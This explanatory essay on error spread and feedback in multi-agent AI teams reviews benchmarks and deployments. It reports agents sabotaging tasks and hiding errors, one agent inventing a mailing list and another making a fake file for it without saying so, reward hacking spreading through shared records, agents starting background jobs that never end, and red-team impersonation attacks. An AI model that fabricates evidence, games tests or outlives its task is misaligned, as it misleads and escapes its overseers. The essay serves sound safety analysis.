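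In supply chains, small changes in what customers buy often become large swings in what factories produce. This is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's supply in stock, and each expects next week's demand to equal this week's. If customers buy 110 units instead of the usual 100, the shop has to replace 110 units and add 10 to its stock, so it orders 120. The wholesaler then has to replace 120 and add 20, so it orders 140. The factory has to replace 140 and add 40, so it orders material for 180.

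| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 |
| Factory orders | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

Each step doubles the change, even though no company has made an arithmetic error. The example assumes orders arrive immediately. If deliveries took time, each company would hold more stock and react to older figures, so the swings would be larger.

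The increase doubles at each step because each company treats the orders it receives as demand, although part of each order only builds up stock. If every company could see what customers buy, the wholesaler and the factory would each raise their stock by only 10 units. Their first orders would be 130 and 140 instead of 140 and 180, so the increase would grow by 10 units per step rather than doubling. For a chain of purchasing agents, passing on the original sales figures with each order might therefore help more than improving each agent's forecasts.

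Cyclic behaviour is one of five kinds of destabilizing dynamics that Hammond and colleagues list for agents that adapt to each other. Another is the feedback loop, as in the book prices. In a phase transition, a small change in conditions causes a sudden change in the whole system, as when the server's queue passes 140. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, even if no rule involves chance, so results from a few starting points are a poor guide to the others. In distributional shift, agents face conditions unlike those in which their developers trained or tested them, and other agents can cause the shift. For instance, a trading program tested on past prices has not been tested in a market that reacts to its trades.

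These dynamics can be hard to recognize. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. An alarm triggered only by overload could miss this kind of failure.

### Limits, pauses and varied timing

A limit is the simplest protection, because it works even if nobody understands the loop. A maximum price would have stopped the two booksellers, and a minimum price would have stopped the program that sold the E-minis. But a limit that is safe for one agent can become a common cause of failure if many agents share it. If a thousand trading programs all stop buying when prices fall by 5%, the market loses a thousand buyers just when their purchases could slow the fall.

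A circuit breaker automatically stops activity when a measurement leaves its normal range, like the pause on the Chicago exchange. Five seconds were enough there because traders could cancel old orders and place new ones in that time. In a retry storm, stopping the server for five steps could make matters worse, because the clients would keep sending requests and the queue would grow. The clients have to pause while the server keeps working. With no new requests, the simulated server could clear a queue of 1,000 in 29 steps. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that operators have often had to restart whole systems or cut off communication to end such failures. The designer of a pause therefore has to know what keeps the loop going and whether it will still be there after the pause.

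Varied timing helps when agents would otherwise all take the same correct action at once. If 1,000 clients lose their connection together and each retries exactly ten seconds later, the server receives 1,000 requests at once. Having each client retry at a random moment within those ten seconds reduces the load to about 100 requests per second. Engineers call this random variation jitter, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends combining it with backoff, because clients that back off by identical amounts still retry together.

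The cars in the first example need the same treatment. If each takes an hour to charge and the agents choose random starting times over four hours, about 2,500 cars charge at once instead of 10,000, and demand rises by about 18 megawatts instead of 70. This costs the owners little if electricity stays cheap all night. But an owner whose agent always starts at the cheapest minute would save slightly more, so an electricity company might have to send households different prices.

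A single developer can add limits, backoff and jitter to an agent, but often cannot see the rest of the loop. Neither bookseller controlled the other's pricing rule, but Amazon could see both prices and could have flagged a textbook listed for more than a million dollars. The operator of a shared market, server or grid is usually best placed to measure the loop gain and step in when it exceeds one.

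## What controlled comparisons of single agents and teams show

Dividing a task affects how errors spread, but a team can also fail because its members use up their budget on messages, or succeed because several agents can explore more possibilities than one. Researchers can measure the combined effect by giving single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and models.

### Six benchmarks and five ways to organize the work

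Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made an unusually broad comparison of this kind, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on 20 to 100 tasks per benchmark, in five architectures:

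- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work without communicating, and a program joins their outputs together.
- Centralized: a lead agent directs three workers and checks their results, as in a star.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds, as in a mesh.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the workers, who can also message each other.

These are the average success rates for three of them:

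| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal commands | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Across all benchmarks and team architectures, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% in relative terms. Individual results ranged from an 80.8% gain for centralized teams on financial analysis (from 34.9% to 63.1%) to a 70% loss for independent teams on planning (from 56.8% to 17.0%).

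Kim and colleagues report that single agents and teams had the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but the budgets seem to have been matched only loosely. According to an appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. Centralized teams also had almost the same average success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens of some kind. The comparison probably favours the teams, so the results where teams did worse are stronger evidence than those where they did better.

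### How far the work can be separated

In the financial tasks, agents could work on different parts of a question at the same time. For a question about a merger, one agent read the news and regulatory material, another searched the company's official filings, and a third assessed the merger's effect on the company's operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to make the same searches one after another and covered less.

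In the planning benchmark, agents craft objects in Minecraft, where each action depends on the result of the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite on a grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, only the third agent did useful work. The first was assigned to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the second to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

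With a fixed token budget, the extra coordination also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralized team about 28. If both had kept to 4,800 tokens per task, the single agent would have had about 670 per turn and the team about 170.

General difficulty does not explain the gap, because Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks nearly identical complexity scores, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for planning. The separability of the work explains it much better, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The complexity score isn't an independent test either, since it partly reflects how much teams struggled on each benchmark. A stronger test would be to rate how separable new tasks are before any team attempts them, then check whether the ratings predict the gains.

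There is also a theoretical reason to expect losses when the parts of a task depend on each other. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* applies the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. An agent that works only from another agent's summary therefore has no more information about the original material than that agent had, and usually has less. A single agent with everything in its context avoids this loss, but it must be able to use all of that context well, which is harder on long tasks.

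### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents.

Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in execution traces, the records of what the agents did. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level.

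The ratios of failed tasks follow from the reported success rates. On financial analysis, the centralized team's ratio is

(1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) ≈ 0.57,

so it failed a little over half as often as a single agent. On planning, the independent team's ratio is

(1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) ≈ 1.92.

The same calculation with the study's overall averages gives much smaller differences:

| Architecture | Average success | Task-level ratio | Trace-level amplification |
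|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level ratio, but only the ratio for independent teams falls within it. Some of the averages seem to come from four of the six benchmarks. Including all six changes the ratio to about 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralized ones, so centralized teams still fail about as often as single agents.

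The 17.2 is not evidence of a feedback loop or a cascade either, because the independent agents exchanged no messages and no agent's error could reach another. Each agent's mistakes stayed in the result because the agents did not vote and the program that joined their outputs did not compare them. The ten report writers, whose work became useless if any part was wrong, also worked independently with nothing to correct their errors.

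It is also unclear what the trace-level measure captures for these teams. It is supposed to reflect coordination failures, but Kim and colleagues found none in independent teams, whose members did not coordinate. The rate of factual errors, a more direct measure from the same study, was 4.6% higher in independent teams than in single agents and an average of 22.7% lower in teams whose members checked each other's work. This difference between the two kinds of team is much smaller than the one between 17.2 and 4.4.

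More links between agents also brought new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

Trace-level amplification did not predict success once the analysis accounted for the teams' other properties (*p* = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect). It appeared to matter more on tasks that single agents already did well (*p* = 0.022), but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 19 effects at once. The analysis could not have settled whether amplification matters, because it used one amplification value per architecture for all benchmarks. With only five values, it could hardly separate amplification from other differences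 between the architectures.

### Does a capable agent still need a team?

According to another much-quoted result, teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The reasoning is that a capable agent leaves few errors for a team to correct, while the cost of coordination remains. In the study's statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

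0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

The exact threshold is unreliable. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236, the saturation effect, is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the result that passes this test is the general relationship between single-agent success and performance, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

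They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of models and benchmarks, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each combination had only 20 tasks, few enough that luck can make the rule look right. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45% of tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to solve 11 of 20 (55%), the team will probably appear worse, and if it happens to solve 7 (35%), the team will probably appear better. The rule would seem to work in both cases, although the team made no difference.

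*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, by Ethan Yang and Xiangcheng Shi, avoids this problem by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the team's gain. The agents handled about 7,950 customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another model playing the customer. In the team, a lead agent talked to the customer, a database agent changed the records, and an adviser checked company policy. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a typical long conversation.

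In the 13 combinations of models and companies that passed Yang and Shi's basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The 45% rule predicted that the team would do better in two of them, but success fell from 33% with the single agent to 19% with the team in the first, and from 34% to 12% in the second. Without the token limit, the team matched the single agent in the second case but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The results varied too much for Yang and Shi to determine whether teams become less useful as models improve.

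About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. To test whether the extra planning caused the loss, the researchers had a single agent plan and review every action under the same limit. In the two cases where the rule had predicted a gain, this agent succeeded 27% and 36% of the time. In both, it beat the team and did not clearly differ from the ordinary single agent. So the loss probably came from dividing the work, or from the particular way the researchers divided it.

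A better-designed team might have lost much less. The lead agent could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it often ordered actions that did not exist or gave them the wrong inputs. Of its orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. This rose to 72% in a small trial where the researchers showed the lead agent the descriptions, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Using a different model to simulate the customer also turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

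The experiment is also one of the few to count harmful actions separately from failed tasks. Single agents made improper changes to records in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference small enough to be chance. Teams more often did nothing when the customer needed a change (268 conversations compared with 126) and more often ran out of tokens (666 compared with none). An unanswered request often does less harm than a wrongly cancelled flight, so the teams' extra failures may have been relatively mild. But there is no clear evidence that the teams' policy adviser prevented harmful changes.

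Kim and colleagues' own test on newer models gave the rule more support, though on a single benchmark. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash do 100 web research tasks:

| Model | Single agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

The gain was smallest for the model that was already at 45%, as the rule predicts. Other patterns did not recur. Independent teams, which had been much worse than single agents at web research, were slightly better with both Gemini models. The statistical model also predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, at 56%, but they reached only 39% to 44%. Anyone choosing an architecture for a late-2026 model would do better to test it on their own tasks than to rely on the formula.

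### One faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied how much damage one faulty agent does to a team. Unlike the planted errors described earlier, which were single false claims, these agents' mistakes continued throughout the task. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors on purpose, or let it work normally and altered its messages before the other agents read them. By default, they changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

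They tested six existing systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with up to four kinds of task: programming, mathematics with hidden traps, translation and judging texts. These were the average drops in performance:

| Structure | Example | Drop with one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A coder passes work to a tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Two agents revise the work together | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Two agents debate in front of a judge | 5.5% |

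The linear teams did worst. An error in them never returns to its source, but it only has to reach the end once to spoil the result. The flat teams had feedback loops but lost less than half as much as the linear teams, probably because the other agent could object and get the work changed. When one agent has a persistent fault, a feedback loop can therefore do more good than harm.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. This suggests that duplication may matter more than hierarchy. In a debate, the faulty agent is one of two that attempt the task, and the judge can choose the other's answer. In the linear teams, only the faulty agent wrote the code, so there was no other version to choose. A manager with only one worker per subtask would have the same problem. To separate the two explanations, researchers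 would need to compare linear and hierarchical teams with equal numbers of agents doing the faulty agent's job.

The drop in performance also varied by task, from 22.6% on programming to 9.9% on mathematics, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. A single error can break a program but leaves most of a translation correct. Teams without a faulty agent outperformed single agents by about 5 points, so one faulty agent could cancel the team's entire advantage.

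Some teams performed better when the researchers inserted errors. A debating team that judged texts improved by up to 12.1%. Perhaps obvious mistakes made the other agents check more carefully.

The researchers tested two protections on the two more vulnerable systems and recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. One instructed every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Such an instruction does not always help, as the failure of self-review against persuasive false claims showed, but the errors here came without persuasive arguments to support them.

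The exact drops are unlikely to hold for late-2026 models, which are much better at programming and at finding bugs. But better models can also do more damage when told to sabotage a task. With GPT-3.5, instructing an agent to make errors reduced performance by only 11.4%, partly because the agent gradually forgot its instructions or failed to make errors at all. With GPT-4o, the drop was 18.2%, because the agent followed the instructions and hid its errors better. Altering messages had almost the same effect with both models (12.1% and 11.3%). Accidental faults may therefore become less dangerous as models improve, but deliberate ones may not.

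### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected failures that teams produced without planted faults. The latest version covers 1,642 execution traces from seven popular frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Human experts who applied the categories separately agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

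| Group of failures | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps that were already complete (16%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9%) |

Many of these failures can also occur with a single agent, which can repeat a step, ignore part of its instructions or do something other than what it has just decided to do. The types that most clearly depend on another agent, such as ignoring its input or withholding information from it, made up less than 3% of the total. This is a reason not to attribute every team's failure to communication between its agents. Interaction may still have done harm, because one agent's mistake may have caused the failure that the researchers recorded for another.

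MAST also cannot show whether teams fail more often than single agents, because the study did not give single agents the same tasks. The shares do not measure harm either, since a repeated step may waste only a few tokens, while one incorrect check can let a serious error into the final result.

The taxonomy is more useful for finding repairs. Changes to the teams' design raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. These gains are worthwhile but modest next to failure rates of at least 41%, so better instructions and checks did not fix most of the failures. Some of the remaining failures were probably due to the models, which are now old. Current agents presumably repeat themselves less and are better at recognizing when a task is finished, so the order of the most common failures may have changed.

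Newer studies still find the same broad groups of failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organizing agents that forecast events. In one case, agents that criticized each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents ended with a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. The paper suggests that developers could predict a team's likely failures from its design alone, but a few cases are not enough to establish this.

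MAST leaves out failures that occur only when agents work for different people and cannot see each other's data, since the teams it covers shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds several of these, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs, or choosing a partner because of how that partner's description is worded. If companies increasingly let their agents deal with other companies' agents, a team may fail because the right agent never joined it.

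## What deployed agent teams show

The controlled comparisons used short tasks whose results researchers could grade. Deployed agents may run for weeks, reread their own old files and deal with people who try to trick them. Their failures are harder to count but can take forms that a benchmark would miss.

Accounts of four deployments are detailed enough to trace how errors moved. Anthropic's research system is a commercial product. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes agents that run small shops in the company's offices. AI Village is a public experiment in which the group AI Digest lets models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. Reid and colleagues analyse one of its failures. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents access to email, storage and chat, and had twenty researchers try to break the agents over two weeks.

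| Deployment | What the agents divided | What they shared | Return path | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research system | Searches on parts of a question | The lead agent's plan | Findings go to the lead agent, which can order more searches | Limits on effort, saved checkpoints |
| Project Vend | Food sales, merchandise, supervision | The model behind shopkeeper and supervisor | A chat channel between those two | Staff who controlled purchases and overruled the agents |
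| AI Village | The planning of an event | A group chat and files | A file that the agents took as evidence | A person who ended the search |
| *Agents of Chaos* | No common task | Chat channels, and one model per channel group | Replies to each other's messages | Owners, and sometimes another agent's warning |

### Dividing research into separate searches

One test question for Anthropic's research system was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the job among subagents and found the right answers, while a single agent searched step by step and failed. A mistake about one company does not affect the search for another, so dividing this kind of work spreads the risk.

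In early versions of the system, the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents searched endlessly for nonexistent sources. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. This was carry-through from the hub, because a vague instruction misled subagents that had no influence on each other. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries.

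Early agents also distracted each other with too many updates. This may have been a feedback loop, with each update prompting more, but Anthropic doesn't describe the exchanges in enough detail to tell. In the released version, subagents could not coordinate with each other, which rules out such a loop. The lead agent also could not redirect a subagent during a search, and one slow search could hold up the whole team.

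Human testers found a common-cause failure that the automated tests had missed. The agents consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Adding more subagents would not have helped, since they all had the same preference. Guidance on judging sources helped, though Anthropic does not publish how often the problem occurred before or after.

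### A supervisor with the shopkeeper's blind spots

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and added two other agents. Clothius made custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting targets and deciding on financial requests. In this phase, the shop rarely had a week with a loss.

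Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash approved 89% of requests to treat customers leniently. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash.

Cash and Claudius also missed the same problem when an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes Cash's weaknesses to the model it shared with Claudius, which would make this a common-cause failure. But Cash may also have followed Claudius's lead. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to show each agent such proposals without the other's opinion.

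The same pair formed a feedback loop at night. Staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting for hours, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Anthropic reports no losses from these conversations, and firmer prompts eventually stopped them.

A fixed procedure worked better than Cash's supervision. Before quoting a price or delivery time, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Prices and waiting times increased, but the quotes became more realistic. The procedure probably worked because it brought in outside information, while Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Clothius also succeeded, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

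None of this shows that a team runs a shop better than one agent. The models, tools and prompts all changed during the experiment, and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. The experiment also lacked a baseline in which Claudius worked alone with the new model and tools.

### A mailing list that did not exist

In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village were organizing an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found no list but didn't report this. Instead, it created an empty file with a name that suggested an export of 93 addresses. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real.

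The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent lost more than eight hours of work, or at least 32 hours in total, before a person ended the search.

If o3 also took the file as confirmation, its invention had returned to it through the environment in a feedback loop. But the loss could have been almost as large without that loop, because the other three agents would still have searched. Correction clearly failed. These agents did not give up even though they had an empty file and people telling them the truth, whereas the simulated agents that clung to a claim about Boston's weather could not check it.

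The team included models from at least two companies, but that mix did not protect it here. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Such a label could have shown the other agents that Sonnet had made the file itself and had no source for it, though nobody has tested whether they would have taken notice.

### Nine days of replies

Shapira and colleagues became interested in endless exchanges between agents after a false alarm. Some agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. The researchers later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the exchange was not a self-sustaining loop.

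The researchers then tried four times to create a loop on purpose. In the first attempt, an agent called Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, each check would change the file, and Ash handed the job to two background programs that had no end point. In the third, another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but cleared up the confusion after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer every message from each other with their thoughts and a new question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

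Under the last instruction, every message produced one reply, so the loop gain was one and the exchange could neither grow nor die out. If three agents had followed the same instruction, each message would have produced two replies, and the number of replies would have doubled every round, reaching 1,024 in the tenth.

With two agents, token use was low, at fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. The whole exchange used about as many tokens as a single successful run under the strictest claim-tracking setting. But the agents began to design a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

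### Warnings and mistakes use the same links

Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, ran on the same Claude model. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse similar requests from the researcher. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests. Copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes, and here the shared channel let the more cautious copy correct the other.

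Their agreement was much weaker evidence in another test. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked its claim by asking the very chat account it had called compromised, then treated each other's agreement as further support. An impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. Because both agents relied on the account, their agreement added no evidence.

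Errors also spread beyond the agents themselves. A researcher impersonating Ash's owner got Ash to send a false accusation to its entire mailing list, an example of carry-through to many recipients at once. In another case, Ash followed a set of rules that an outsider could secretly edit, and it shared a link to them with another agent unprompted. But an agent also refused repeated attempts to make it broadcast malicious instructions. Cutting all connections between agents would have kept the accusation from reaching other agents, but it would also have blocked Doug's warning.

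### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can copy bad methods as well as false claims. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Although the experiments were controlled, the agents shared a record of earlier work, as deployed teams often do. Vaid also tested several controls that an operator might use.

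The agents solved programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Team members had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the difference to that sentence in their instructions. Only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without the sentence, while 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with it. The first wave of cheating was therefore a common-cause failure, because the team members shared the same instruction.

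Seeing an accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating to 94%, from 4% among agents that saw only honest work. The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the experiments became more likely to cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

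Several changes to what agents saw reduced cheating. The rows for one and two team warnings come from the same experiment. The others come from different ones, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent warns the team once | 76% | 15% |
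| The team receives two warnings | 76% | 3% |
| Honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| A new agent takes over the next problem, with only written notes | 70% | 39% |

The last row concerns agents that had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem. Agents without that experience cheated 32% of the time, so starting with a new agent removed most of the carried-over effect. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 82% of warned agents still cheated when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

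An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw the rejected work in the record still cheated. The reviewer would presumably have rejected most of their cheats too, so the main harm would be wasted work. An operator could prevent some of this waste by hiding rejected code from the other agents, but those agents would then lose a record of what had already failed.

Vaid ran networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, or by about 40% per round. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the ordinary agents, so it cannot have directly caused most of the first 11%. Some agents probably cheated because they saw honest code fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, six failing teammates were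 enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. The rise in the networks therefore combines a common cause, the faulty test, with a cascade of cheating between neighbours, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

### Testing the whole team

Reid and colleagues match controls to types of failure but let the operator choose which to use, because a control worthwhile for a bank may be excessive for a lunchroom shop. They recommend testing the assembled team in stages, starting with few agents and limited actions in an isolated environment. Testers can then add agents and permissions, and introduce faults such as missing subagents or contradictory tool results.

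Some failures appear only when agents interact. Vaid's results are good evidence of this, since a test of single agents would have recorded 7% cheating and missed the 94%. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with observations of real use, because neither is enough alone.

This testing requires many long runs. Anthropic started with about 20 questions, which is enough to detect a change that raises success from 30% to 80%. But a team that fails disastrously in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of completing 20 tests without such a failure. The operator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Each run also has to last long enough for the failure to develop. A one-hour test would have missed most of the four-day search for the mailing list.

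### Limits on spending, repetition and access

A limit works only if it caps what the loop uses up. A maximum number of subagents would have prevented Anthropic's lead agent from starting 50 for a simple question. Anthropic instead wrote guidelines into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. A spending limit would probably not have stopped the exchange between Ash and Flux, which used about 7,000 tokens a day, because useful work often requires far more. A maximum number of replies or an expiry date would have ended it.

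Ending a conversation is also not enough if agents have started other programs. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a lead agent should also shut down its subagents, and that every agent should have a limited lifespan. The same rule would have to cover background programs like those Ash created.

Usage limits can interrupt good work. In the customer-service experiment, teams ran out of tokens in about a third of conversations. If agents share a daily allowance, a single wasteful agent can use it up and stop the others. Separate allowances prevent this but leave some of the budget unused.

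Isolation limits how far errors can spread. It includes separate contexts for separate tasks, few permissions per agent, and saved states the team can restore after a fault. The experiment with new agents taking over supports isolation, but *Agents of Chaos* shows a drawback. Ash detected an impersonator in one chat channel, then accepted the same false identity in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. Operators might keep work separate but share warnings across the team, provided someone can verify them, since a false warning would spread just as easily.

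Reid and colleagues also favour structured hand-offs, in which agents fill in a form instead of passing on free text. In their hypothetical example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have seen the empty field and asked. Forms take effort to design and reduce flexibility. They address missing information, but a form would not have stopped the "105K units" error in the factory example, because 105,000 is a valid number. Catching that error would take a further check, such as a comparison with earlier orders.

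### Checks and monitoring

Independent checks are meant to catch common-cause failures. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models for different agents, having agents answer privately first, and regularly comparing answers with an outside source. The deployments most strongly support comparison with an outside source. Claudius did better when it had to look up prices, while the agents in AI Village believed a false claim about the mailing list even though they ran on different models. That one case is weak evidence against mixing models, because nobody knows how many other false claims the mix had stopped.

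People can also act as independent checkers, and they did most of the correcting in Project Vend, but their time is limited. If ten agents each request approval every five minutes, they produce 960 requests in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 240. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend automatically approving low-risk, reversible actions and setting a maximum reviewer workload, above which the system slows down or pauses. Without that limit, reviewers may start approving requests without reading them.

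Monitoring the whole system helps find loops and trace errors to their source. Anthropic could not explain why its research agents missed obvious information until it recorded their full sequence of actions. A similar record might have saved Flux, because it would have shown the person who was prompting the agents. These records take time to analyse and may contain private conversations. To protect privacy, Anthropic monitored patterns of decisions and interactions without reading the conversations.

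A monitor also needs the power to intervene. The people who watched AI Village knew the list was fictional, but telling the agents so did not end the search. The claim-tracking program barely helped when it could detect false claims but not block them. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause work, withdraw an agent's access to tools and reverse its actions. They also warn that rewarding agents in training for good scores from a monitor could teach them to hide problems from the monitor.

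### Why the failure rates are unknown

These cases don't show how often agent teams spread risk and how often they amplify it. People remember a failure like the four-day search for a list that didn't exist, but the news rarely covers one agent correcting another's mistake. Public incident databases mostly record harm that is already known, and companies have reason to keep other failures private to protect their reputations.

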